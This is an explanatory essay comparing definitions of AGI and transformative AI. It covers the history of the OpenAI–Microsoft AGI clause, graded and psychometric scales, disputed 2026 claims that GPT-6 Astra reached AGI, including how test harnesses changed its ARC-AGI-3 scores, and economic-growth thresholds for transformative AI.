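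The clause then changed several times, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the changes through the companies' announcements and press reports. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as a condition in addition to outperforming humans at most valuable work.

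A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it also tests business success. An excellent system might never earn $100 billion if competitors sold something similar for less. The condition also left room for argument because it required only that the systems be able to make the money. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause with contracts that use triggers nobody can dispute. Some catastrophe bonds, for example, now depend on the wind speed at a particular place instead of on total insurance losses, but there is no comparable measurement for AGI.

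OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last until 2032, even for models built after AGI. But the definition still mattered, because OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI. The panel removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but it did not make the definition clearer, and the announcement included no criteria for the experts to apply. Neither chief executive seemed attached to the concept. According to The Decoder, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August, and Nadella had dismissed companies' own claims to have reached it as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

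In February 2026, Microsoft published a joint statement confirming that the definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the clause no longer applies. The published terms support this conclusion, because the payments end in 2030 and Microsoft's licence ends in 2032 regardless of what OpenAI builds.

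### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues grade AI systems by level, much as engineers grade self-driving cars, instead of arguing over a single threshold for AGI. They rate performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). The same performance levels apply to both narrow and general systems.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example |
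|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The Go program AlphaGo |
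| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's standard on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at level 1, "Emerging AGI". It wrote short essays and simple code at level 2, but was weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy.

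Other definitions of AGI are far apart on this scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because they could do so many kinds of things, a standard that corresponds to level 1. Morris and colleagues match Legg's original definition to level 2 and OpenAI's charter to level 4.

Level 2 is more demanding than the word "competent" suggests. On each task, a system is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is judged against that of fluent, literate English speakers. A Competent AGI would have to equal the median tax accountant at tax returns, the median translator at translation and the median programmer at programming. No human can do all that, so Legg's phrase about what people can typically do may not belong on the same level.

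The scale also lacks a test. As Scientific American points out, Morris and colleagues specify neither which tasks to use nor how many a system must do before it counts as general. Two examiners with different lists of tasks could place the same system at different levels.

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a scale based on time. Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t to do them. A one-minute AGI might answer questions about a short passage, and a one-hour AGI might sit an exam or write a short article. A one-month AGI would have to carry out projects such as founding a company. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, since longer projects can usually be divided into parts.

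Ngo's definition makes "human-level" a matter of degree and compares the system with experts, but it still leaves out cost. Its t resembles METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes half the time. However, METR's tasks are largely about software, whereas Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks and requires the system to beat most experts. A model with a 24-hour time horizon is therefore not necessarily a one-day AGI.

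In a December 2025 interview for Google DeepMind's podcast, Legg also divided AGI into two levels. He described "minimal AGI" as an agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do, and "full AGI" as one that covers everything human minds can achieve, including exceptional feats. Hassabis's general relativity test is a test for full AGI, so the two co-founders are forecasting different events when they give dates for AGI.

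### Psychometric definitions

Some AI researchers have borrowed methods from psychologists, who have been measuring human abilities for more than a century. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving people many different tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

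The list has ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. Examiners score a system on small tasks adapted from human tests, and the system counts as AGI only if it scores 100%.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
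| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models are old by late-2026 standards, but the pattern in their scores is still useful. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues measure cognitive ability rather than the ability to do a job, so they leave out specialised professional skills, physical abilities and economic effects. They also set no limit on cost. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the standard list of human abilities has sixteen broad categories, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that are mainly physical or sensory.

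Averaging the ten ability scores can hide a serious weakness. If a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on memory storage, its arithmetic mean is 90%, which looks close to human level even though the system can't remember anything new from one day to the next. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root, is 0 because one of the scores is 0.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds a new score from this objection. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, written as fractions, the generalised mean is:

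M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of p between −1 and 1 and takes the average. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the one Hendrycks and colleagues published.)

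The 24% depends heavily on how Fourati treats scores of zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. That gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, and it would give the imaginary system with nine perfect scores about 25%. If the replacement were 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% and its final score about 36%. Fourati also argues that 24% is realistic because GPT-5 did about as badly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, where different versions scored 10% and 18%. But the two scales are unrelated, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

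The objection to averaging is still a sound criticism of using the total to measure progress. It doesn't affect the definition, because a system can reach 100% only by getting full marks for every ability. The imaginary system with no memory would score 90%, so it would not be AGI.

A harder problem for the psychometric approach is that the tests were designed for people. Human abilities tend to go together, so a short test can indicate a lot about what else someone can do. Machines' abilities are much more uneven. A machine that does well on the bar exam or a similar test can't necessarily do what a person with the same score could, as Mitchell points out in Scientific American. Some psychologists reject the idea of general intelligence even for humans. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, argues that it doesn't exist and that abilities can conflict. Young children, for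 instance, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning.

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework deals with some of these difficulties. In it, Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Mathematics and general knowledge have no category of their own. Instead of a total score, a system would get a profile showing where it falls within the human range on each ability, so a lack of memory would still be visible. Alongside the framework, Google launched a public competition to create some of the tests it needs.

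### Where the definitions disagree

These definitions disagree mostly about what a system must be able to do and whom it must match.

Definitions of AGI differ most clearly on whether it must be able to do physical work. Gubrud's definition and the coffee test include it, and in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that could grease a car and have a fight. Morris, Hendrycks, METR and Legg leave physical tasks out. Mitchell argues that definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. OpenAI's charter could be read either way, since much valuable work is manual, but Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021 and probably didn't mean to include physical work. Leaving it out makes AGI easier to reach, but also means that AGI's arrival would automate less of the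 economy.

Definitions also differ on whether the system has to keep learning. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan defines AGI as AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human can, and Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn new skills. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, goes furthest by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks. On that view, a machine that already knew every job but couldn't learn a new one would not be intelligent. OpenAI's charter doesn't mention learning, but meeting its definition may require it in practice. People spend their first weeks in most jobs learning how things are done, and a system that didn't retain what it learned each day would struggle to outperform them.

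The choice of human to compare a system with makes at least as much difference, and each of the following standards could reasonably be called human-level. Emerging AGI has to match an unskilled person, while Hendrycks and colleagues require the level of a well-educated adult. METR requires expert-level work, Ngo requires a system to beat most experts, and Hassabis's test uses Einstein as the standard.

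Definitions differ on whether one system has to do everything. Muehlhauser imagined a "Kludge AI" made by joining the best specialised programs. He did not count it as general, because it would be superhuman at a few tasks but terrible at most others, and couldn't necessarily apply what it learned in one area to another. OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems", which would allow a group of specialised programs to qualify if together they could do most jobs. The 2019 contract with Microsoft changed this to "a highly autonomous system", so a single system had to do those jobs. Commercial products make the distinction hard to apply. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which chooses between a faster model and a slower one for each question, and scored the combination as one system.

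## Whether the AI models of 2026 meet the definitions of AGI

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can answer questions and operate ordinary computer programs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether Astra qualified and ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X without qualification that "AGI has arrived".

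Neither Brockman nor Huang named a test for AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman was using an OpenAI description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and that Huang gave no definition. But "smarter" doesn't specify what to measure. In comments to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans OpenAI meant, what the systems were smarter at, and with which tools and memory.

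Brockman told Fortune (2026) that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but that it had come in bits and pieces. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the model to cross most people's AGI threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. Huang had already declared in March that AGI had been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). On that occasion he was responding to a specific test, the podcaster Lex Fridman's idea of an AI that could build a billion-dollar company.

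Both men had money at stake, which is a reason to check the claim but not evidence against it. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

### Astra and the older tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which is linked to a long-running AGI research conference, compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) starts from the position that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. For the oldest test, Turing's imitation game, it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.

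The best evidence of that kind comes from a controlled experiment by Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Judges held five-minute typed conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then chose which was the human. They picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it had been told to play a particular character, and 36% of the time without that instruction. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, therefore passed a short version of Turing's test, but only with the right instructions.

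To pass the Lovelace test, a program must originate something that its designers can't explain by its design. The AGI Society points to earlier GPT models here too. Engineers can rarely explain any particular output of a large neural network, so almost every chatbot passes on a loose reading of the test. But if an explanation in principle is enough to fail a program, none can ever pass, because a sceptic can always say that the training explains the output.

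Astra's published results provide much less evidence about tests that involve a body or a job. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores aren't percentages of a human worker's ability, but the last two seem too low for a system that can already take over most office jobs.

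The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's work. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. The company said that a stronger, unreleased model had produced the proof and Astra had then formalised and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. If it holds, it counts towards what OpenAI's systems can do together, but several definitions of AGI require a single system, so it doesn't count towards Astra meeting those.

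The verdicts below are for Astra and the other public models of late 2026. "Not shown" means that no published result settles the matter.

| Definition or test | Met? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's game, five minutes of typing | Yes, in 2025 | Longer questioning by experts |
| Loebner rules, 30 minutes with pictures and sound | Not shown | A controlled trial |
| Coffee test | Not shown | A robot that copes with any kitchen |
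| University degree | Not shown | A system that enrols and finishes the course |
| Nilsson's employment test | Not shown | Complete automation of a range of jobs |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | Results across most paid work |
| METR's definition | Not shown | Expert-level work on projects lasting months |
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues, level 1) | Yes, by 2023 | Nothing |
| Competent AGI (level 2) | Arguable | An agreed list of tasks, with scores from skilled adults |
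| Ngo's one-hour AGI | Arguable | Timed comparisons with experts in most fields |
| Ngo's one-month AGI | Not shown | The same, for month-long projects |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not shown | Full marks on all ten abilities, including storing new memories |
| Hassabis's 1911 test | Not shown | A system trained only on what people knew in 1911 |

Further testing could quickly change some of these verdicts. OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, GDPval, is directly relevant to its charter's definition of AGI. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the company reported no GDPval result for Astra, so the claim that came closest to an official announcement lacked a result from the company's own test. A high score would have strengthened the claim, although a set of separate tasks is still much easier than a job.

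Competent AGI is the most borderline case. Astra probably equals the median skilled adult at many kinds of desk work, and far exceeds that level at mathematics and programming. It is unclear whether that amounts to "most" non-physical tasks, because nobody has listed the tasks to be counted. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, bases the conclusion in its title on Forrester's own staged definition.

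### Why one benchmark gave two answers

Much of the excitement about Astra came from one test, ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The test consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to win. People can solve all the games. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the leading AI models scored under 1%.

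OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both that score and a much lower one, 62.7%. The model and the games were the same for both scores, which differed because of the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes its moves back.

With the standard harness, the model loses its earlier reasoning and keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses older parts of the conversation when it gets too long.

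ARC Prize ran both versions at six levels of reasoning effort, and the results suggest that memory mattered far more than effort. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", but no more than 62.7% with the standard harness at any setting. The adapter's best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Several news outlets then compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

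The next generation of models narrowed the gap between the two setups but did not close it. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both from November. Two November posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, give the standard-harness scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest published score |
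|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.72% |

Which model comes first depends on the setup. OpenAI's model is ahead when it can use its own memory system, and Anthropic's is ahead when both have to rely on notes.

### Whether memory and tools are part of the system

The Decoder reports that OpenAI argued in August, before Astra existed, that a benchmark never measures a model alone, because some technical setup always surrounds it. ARC Prize answered that a standard setup without provider-specific settings makes comparisons between companies fair. Both are right, because they are addressing different questions. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both scores.

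OpenAI has the better argument on the question of AGI. Nearly all the definitions describe a system, and a customer who uses Astra gets the memory along with the model. The comparison with people also supports this, since the human players remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman goes further and says it is a detail whether a system stores its memories in its network or writes them in a scratchpad, as long as it can learn and adapt.

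ARC Prize doesn't entirely agree, because it expects a future AGI to solve the games with the standard harness too, by deciding for itself what to write down. That seems reasonable to want from a very capable system, but it is an extra requirement, and a person with severe amnesia would probably fail it.

It is harder to decide whether tools should count as part of the system. In another setup, Astra could run code, and it wrote programs for each game, including a maze solver and a module that predicted the movements of patrolling guards. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human players had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. But Astra wrote the programs itself, so it might be better to distinguish what a system brings to every task from what people have built for one particular test.

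*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, and that all the winning entries can run offline. Competition entries can be tuned to the contest in a way that general products can't, so a score like this is weak evidence of general intelligence, just as strong play was for chess programs.

ARC Prize said at the launch in March that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, and repeated this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most situations in life lack.

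### The case that AGI has arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google makes the most thoughtful case that AGI already exists, and it has little to do with Astra. He separates how general a system is from how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but people could ask them to do almost anything. He tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived with language models, because predicting text well requires knowledge of the world it describes.

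One objection is that language and thought are separable in people, since some patients with brain damage lose the ability to use words but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas accepts this but says that language models are built differently, with no clear division between their language and their reasoning.

If he is right, Huang was correct that AGI is here, but it arrived several years before Huang announced it. The argument gives no reason to date its arrival to September 2026.

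The best argument for that date is that Astra added quick learning, which critics had long said was missing. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of moves among those who finished each level of each game. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. But Astra was learning the rules of small games and remembering them until each game ended, whereas a new employee has to learn for months and retain what they learn.

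### The case that it has not

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is very likely right, but such failures would refute only the claim that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities, and most definitions of AGI require a system to match only most of them. Walsh also thinks that ARC-AGI-3 measures just one part of intelligence, and that there may never be a single test for AGI because the intelligence has to be general.

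Johnson objects more fundamentally that Astra has not been shown to be AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it against. She calls AGI "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". If she is right, her objection applies equally to claims that AGI has not arrived, which is a reason to drop the question or to ask it separately for each definition.

Two veterans of the field told Musser what they still find lacking. Joscha Bach expects a truly intelligent system to be far more compact than today's models and to learn better from much less reading. These criteria concern how a system gets its abilities, which most definitions of AGI deliberately exclude. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, criticized it for doing only what he could do himself, though faster. But a machine that can do whatever an expert can do, and faster, would meet nearly every definition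 in the table. His other complaint, that it has no creative spark, is harder to test and looks weaker after the mathematics of that autumn.

I think the hardest objection to calling these models AGI is that they are unreliable, and this objection doesn't depend on expert authority. A system that does a task very well nine times but fails disastrously the tenth can't be left to do it unsupervised.

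In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on the day of the launch, Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that the model is a genuine advance but calls the robustness of its new abilities the key unknown. He expects plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, where nobody can check each step automatically.

Marcus replied that Huang's announcement came with "no evidence and no definitions". He judged the claim by ten varied tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet, in which success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester accuses Marcus of changing his standard, since Marcus had helped write the definition published by Hendrycks and colleagues, and several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint is fair, but the earlier definition wouldn't help Huang much, because it requires full marks on every ability.

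Shortly before the launch, Sam Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said in the same interview that it was "sort of" here, or close.

### A drive to the Bay Area

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares heading for AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. The destination is vague, but this only matters near the end. Someone leaving New York can say the trip will take four or five days, whichever suburb they have in mind. An hour from San Francisco, the passengers can disagree about whether they have already arrived, and all of them can have reasonable arguments.

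It was reasonable to use a term as vague as AGI decades ago. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 expected AGI in about 2030, and the various definitions turn out to be met at different times between 2023 and 2040. The forecast would have been roughly right on most of them, and far more informative than "never" or "next year". But the same vagueness makes a forecast in December 2026 that AGI is two years away useless, because Emerging AGI had already been achieved years earlier, while passing the coffee test within two years would require rapid progress in robotics.

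The comparison also assumes that the definitions lie close together, as the towns around San Francisco do. Many AI researchers seem to disagree, since their median dates for two milestones that sound almost the same are 69 years apart. Capabilities could also arrive in different orders. A machine could prove famous theorems long before it could make coffee in a stranger's house, and someone who had expected both at the same time would have been wrong about how AI develops as well as where AGI begins.

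The term "AGI" is still useful for describing the direction of AI progress, but a forecast for the next few years needs an operational definition. That definition should specify even the test setup, because changing only the harness moved Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 points at the same level of reasoning effort.

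## What counts as transformative AI

Every definition of AGI involves choosing which abilities matter. A forecaster can avoid that choice by asking how AI affects the world. In 2016, Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He argued that it is a mistake to dismiss a third such transition as unprecedented, since two have happened in roughly the last 10,000 years.

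The definition doesn't specify what the software would be like. Ajeya Cotra, who was then forecasting transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, told Filan (2021) in the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* that people would ask what happens if an AI has no feelings or can't love, or whether it would be one program or many. Defining the milestone by its impact let the foundation set those debates aside and focus on the upheaval it wanted to prepare for.

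### Three ways to qualify

Karnofsky thought the short definition left a great deal to personal judgement, so he added a longer one. Under it, AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- AI systems can do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that later gets most of the credit for a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution.
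- AI systems can do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, without help and at about the cost of employing people.
- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes so advanced that it is the main driver of such a transition.

The longer definition is not purely about effects, because its condition about jobs tests what the systems are able to do, whether or not anyone hires them. The office program that a company keeps in-house for two years is not yet transformative by the short definition, but it could meet the longer one on the day the engineers finish it, as long as it costs about as much as human workers and can do enough of the world's paid work.

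The condition about science requires that the systems be able to do the research and that the resulting technology change the world. The condition about surveillance and weapons depends only on effects. Karnofsky accepts that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks AI that met the longer one would quite likely meet the shorter one too.

Fixing the list of jobs at 2016 means that jobs still count after machines take them over. Otherwise, driving would stop counting once machines had taken it over, because it would no longer be a common job. The choice between counting jobs and counting wages also makes a large difference. Many of the world's workers do poorly paid manual work, while office workers earn a disproportionate share of the wages, so a program without a robot body could come much closer to half the wages than to half the jobs.

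### How large a change

Open Philanthropy found that most people who read the short definition imagined too small a change. They had often heard that AI would bring a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means a much smaller change. To show the scale it had in mind, the foundation charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than any other, including those around the Black Death, the two world wars and what people call the second and third industrial revolutions.

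*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, defines three levels of change, with separate names for the smaller ones. At every level, the change must be "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it even if it had the will, knowledge and resources to try.

| Level | Change the AI could bring about | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
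| Narrowly transformative AI | Irreversible change mainly in one area, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Irreversible change in most important areas of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Change that is also extreme enough to alter measures of human progress radically, or to reverse trends that seemed permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

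The levels also depend on how many areas of life a change reaches and how extreme it is, because a change can be irreversible without being transformative. The QWERTY keyboard, for example, has been almost impossible to replace since the nineteenth century, but it hasn't transformed civilisation.

The scheme is useful, but its labels can mislead anyone comparing forecasts. What Karnofsky calls transformative AI is *radically* transformative AI in this table, while plain "transformative AI" only has to match the impact of electricity. All three levels include AI with the *potential* to cause such change, so a system could qualify before it had changed anything.

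Other writers use the term more loosely still. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote a 2018 definition by Horowitz that covers any AI that can "go beyond a narrow task" but falls short of superintelligence. An ordinary chatbot would meet that definition. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an "extreme change" scenario in which GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year, is 32% higher by 2030. That means average growth of 7% to 9% a year over four years, depending on whether the 32% is measured against today's GDP or against what GDP would otherwise have been. Growth like that would astonish most economists, but it is well below the rate Cotra had in mind.

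### AI that automates science

Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) focuses on one kind of AI that he believed could be transformative, which he called PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA consists of AI systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological progress.

PASTA resembles the science condition from 2016, but an examiner could decide whether an AI qualifies without waiting for an invention to change the world. The examiner could in principle remove the people from a range of research projects and see whether the work continued at full speed. PASTA wouldn't need to do every human job. It could be very bad at teaching children or selling houses, but it would need some way of running physical experiments.

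The definition doesn't specify how much science has to speed up. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for the last two centuries. Karnofsky suggests in *Forecasting transformative AI* that it might grow by 100% a year or more with PASTA, but this growth rate isn't part of the definition.

Automation could also happen gradually. A scientist from 1900 might think most of science was automated long ago, because computers now do the calculations, draw the graphs and run the simulations. If machines' share of the remaining work rose from 90% to 99% over many years, PASTA could arrive without a sudden jump in growth.

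### A tenfold acceleration

Cotra's 2020 report quantifies the comparison with the industrial revolution. As quoted in *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines*, it defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. If such software appears in year Y, the definition implies that the world economy will more than double by year Y + 4.

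Economists measure the world economy by gross world product, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. If it grows at a rate g each year, the time it takes to double is:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 3% growth, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 30%, it is 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years. Cotra gave Filan similar round figures, a doubling every 25 years now and every two and a half years after transformative AI.

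| Growth per year | Time to double | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 690 years | Cotra's rough figure for 3000 BC |
| 2% | 35 years | Leading economies over the last century or so |
| 3% | 23 years | Roughly the world economy now |
| 20% | 3.8 years | Just enough to double output in four years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Ten times the present rate |
| 100% | 1 year | What Karnofsky thinks PASTA might bring |

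In ten years, world output would grow by about a third at 3% annual growth, but to nearly 14 times its starting level at 30%. Reaching that level at 3% would take almost 90 years.

The four-year test is a little easier to pass than a full tenfold acceleration. An economy that grew by 30% a year for four years would almost triple. Even if it grew at the old rate for the first year, while businesses installed the software, it would still more than double by the end of the fourth. Steady growth of 20% a year would be just enough to double it. This fits Coefficient Giving's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, which describes Cotra's threshold as growth of about 20–30% a year.

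Growth has accelerated this much before, but that twentyfold rise took about 5,000 years. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra estimated that growth was about 0.1% a year in 3000 BC and still well below 1% before the industrial revolution. The leading economies have since grown at about 2% a year. The world total grows faster, partly because poorer countries are catching up.

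How closely the tenfold threshold matches the industrial revolution depends on how fast the economy was growing beforehand. If growth was 0.2%, the revolution made it ten times faster, but if it was 0.5%, the revolution made it only four times faster. Estimates of output from centuries ago are too rough to settle this, and some economists don't trust them at all. The threshold is therefore best understood as a convenient round number of about the right size.

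Cotra's forecast used a more specific milestone. She estimated when developers could afford the computing power to train a "transformative model", a single AI model that would cause the acceleration in growth if people ran copies of it everywhere. Her starting example was a virtual worker who could do any remote job about as well, quickly and cheaply as a person. She thought such a worker would be sufficient but not quite necessary, because a somewhat less capable model with a few superhuman strengths might have the same effect.

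### AI that governments ban

Suppose a laboratory builds software that could run most of the world's businesses, but every government bans it. By Karnofsky's short definition, the software isn't transformative, because it hasn't caused a transition. It might still meet his condition about jobs, and it could meet Cotra's definition, which assumes that people use the software wherever they could profit from it.

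That assumption keeps a technology forecast from depending on politics, but it also means that nobody can check the result against growth statistics. Anyone checking it would have to estimate what growth would have been without the ban, perhaps from a trial in one country, and economists who disagreed about AI beforehand would probably disagree about the estimate too.

Milder laws are harder to account for than a complete ban. If a hospital must pay a doctor to approve each of the software's decisions, the software saves less money and is profitable in fewer places. Cotra's short definition doesn't specify whether to count the doctor's salary as a cost of using the software or ignore it as a legal obstacle.

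### Changes that are slow, or that growth doesn't measure

The effects of a transition may appear long after it has become unavoidable. Open Philanthropy notes that the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most of it came later. A forecaster in 1750 who predicted a "transformative steam engine by 1810" might have been right, but nobody could have confirmed it in 1811. Open Philanthropy thinks AI developments in the next few decades might similarly "lock in" a transformation that takes longer to unfold.

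Cotra's four-year test gives a much quicker answer, but it excludes slow transformations, however large. If AI doubled world growth from 3% to 6% for 50 years, output would rise 18-fold instead of about fourfold. That AI would still fail the test because a doubling of growth is far short of a tenfold acceleration.

Some changes would barely appear in growth figures. AI surveillance that made a dictatorship impossible to overthrow might even slow the economy. A growth threshold would miss this case, but Karnofsky's condition about surveillance and weapons could cover it. Economists also look beyond growth. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists growth as one of nine "Grand Challenges", along with income distribution, decision-making power and safety.

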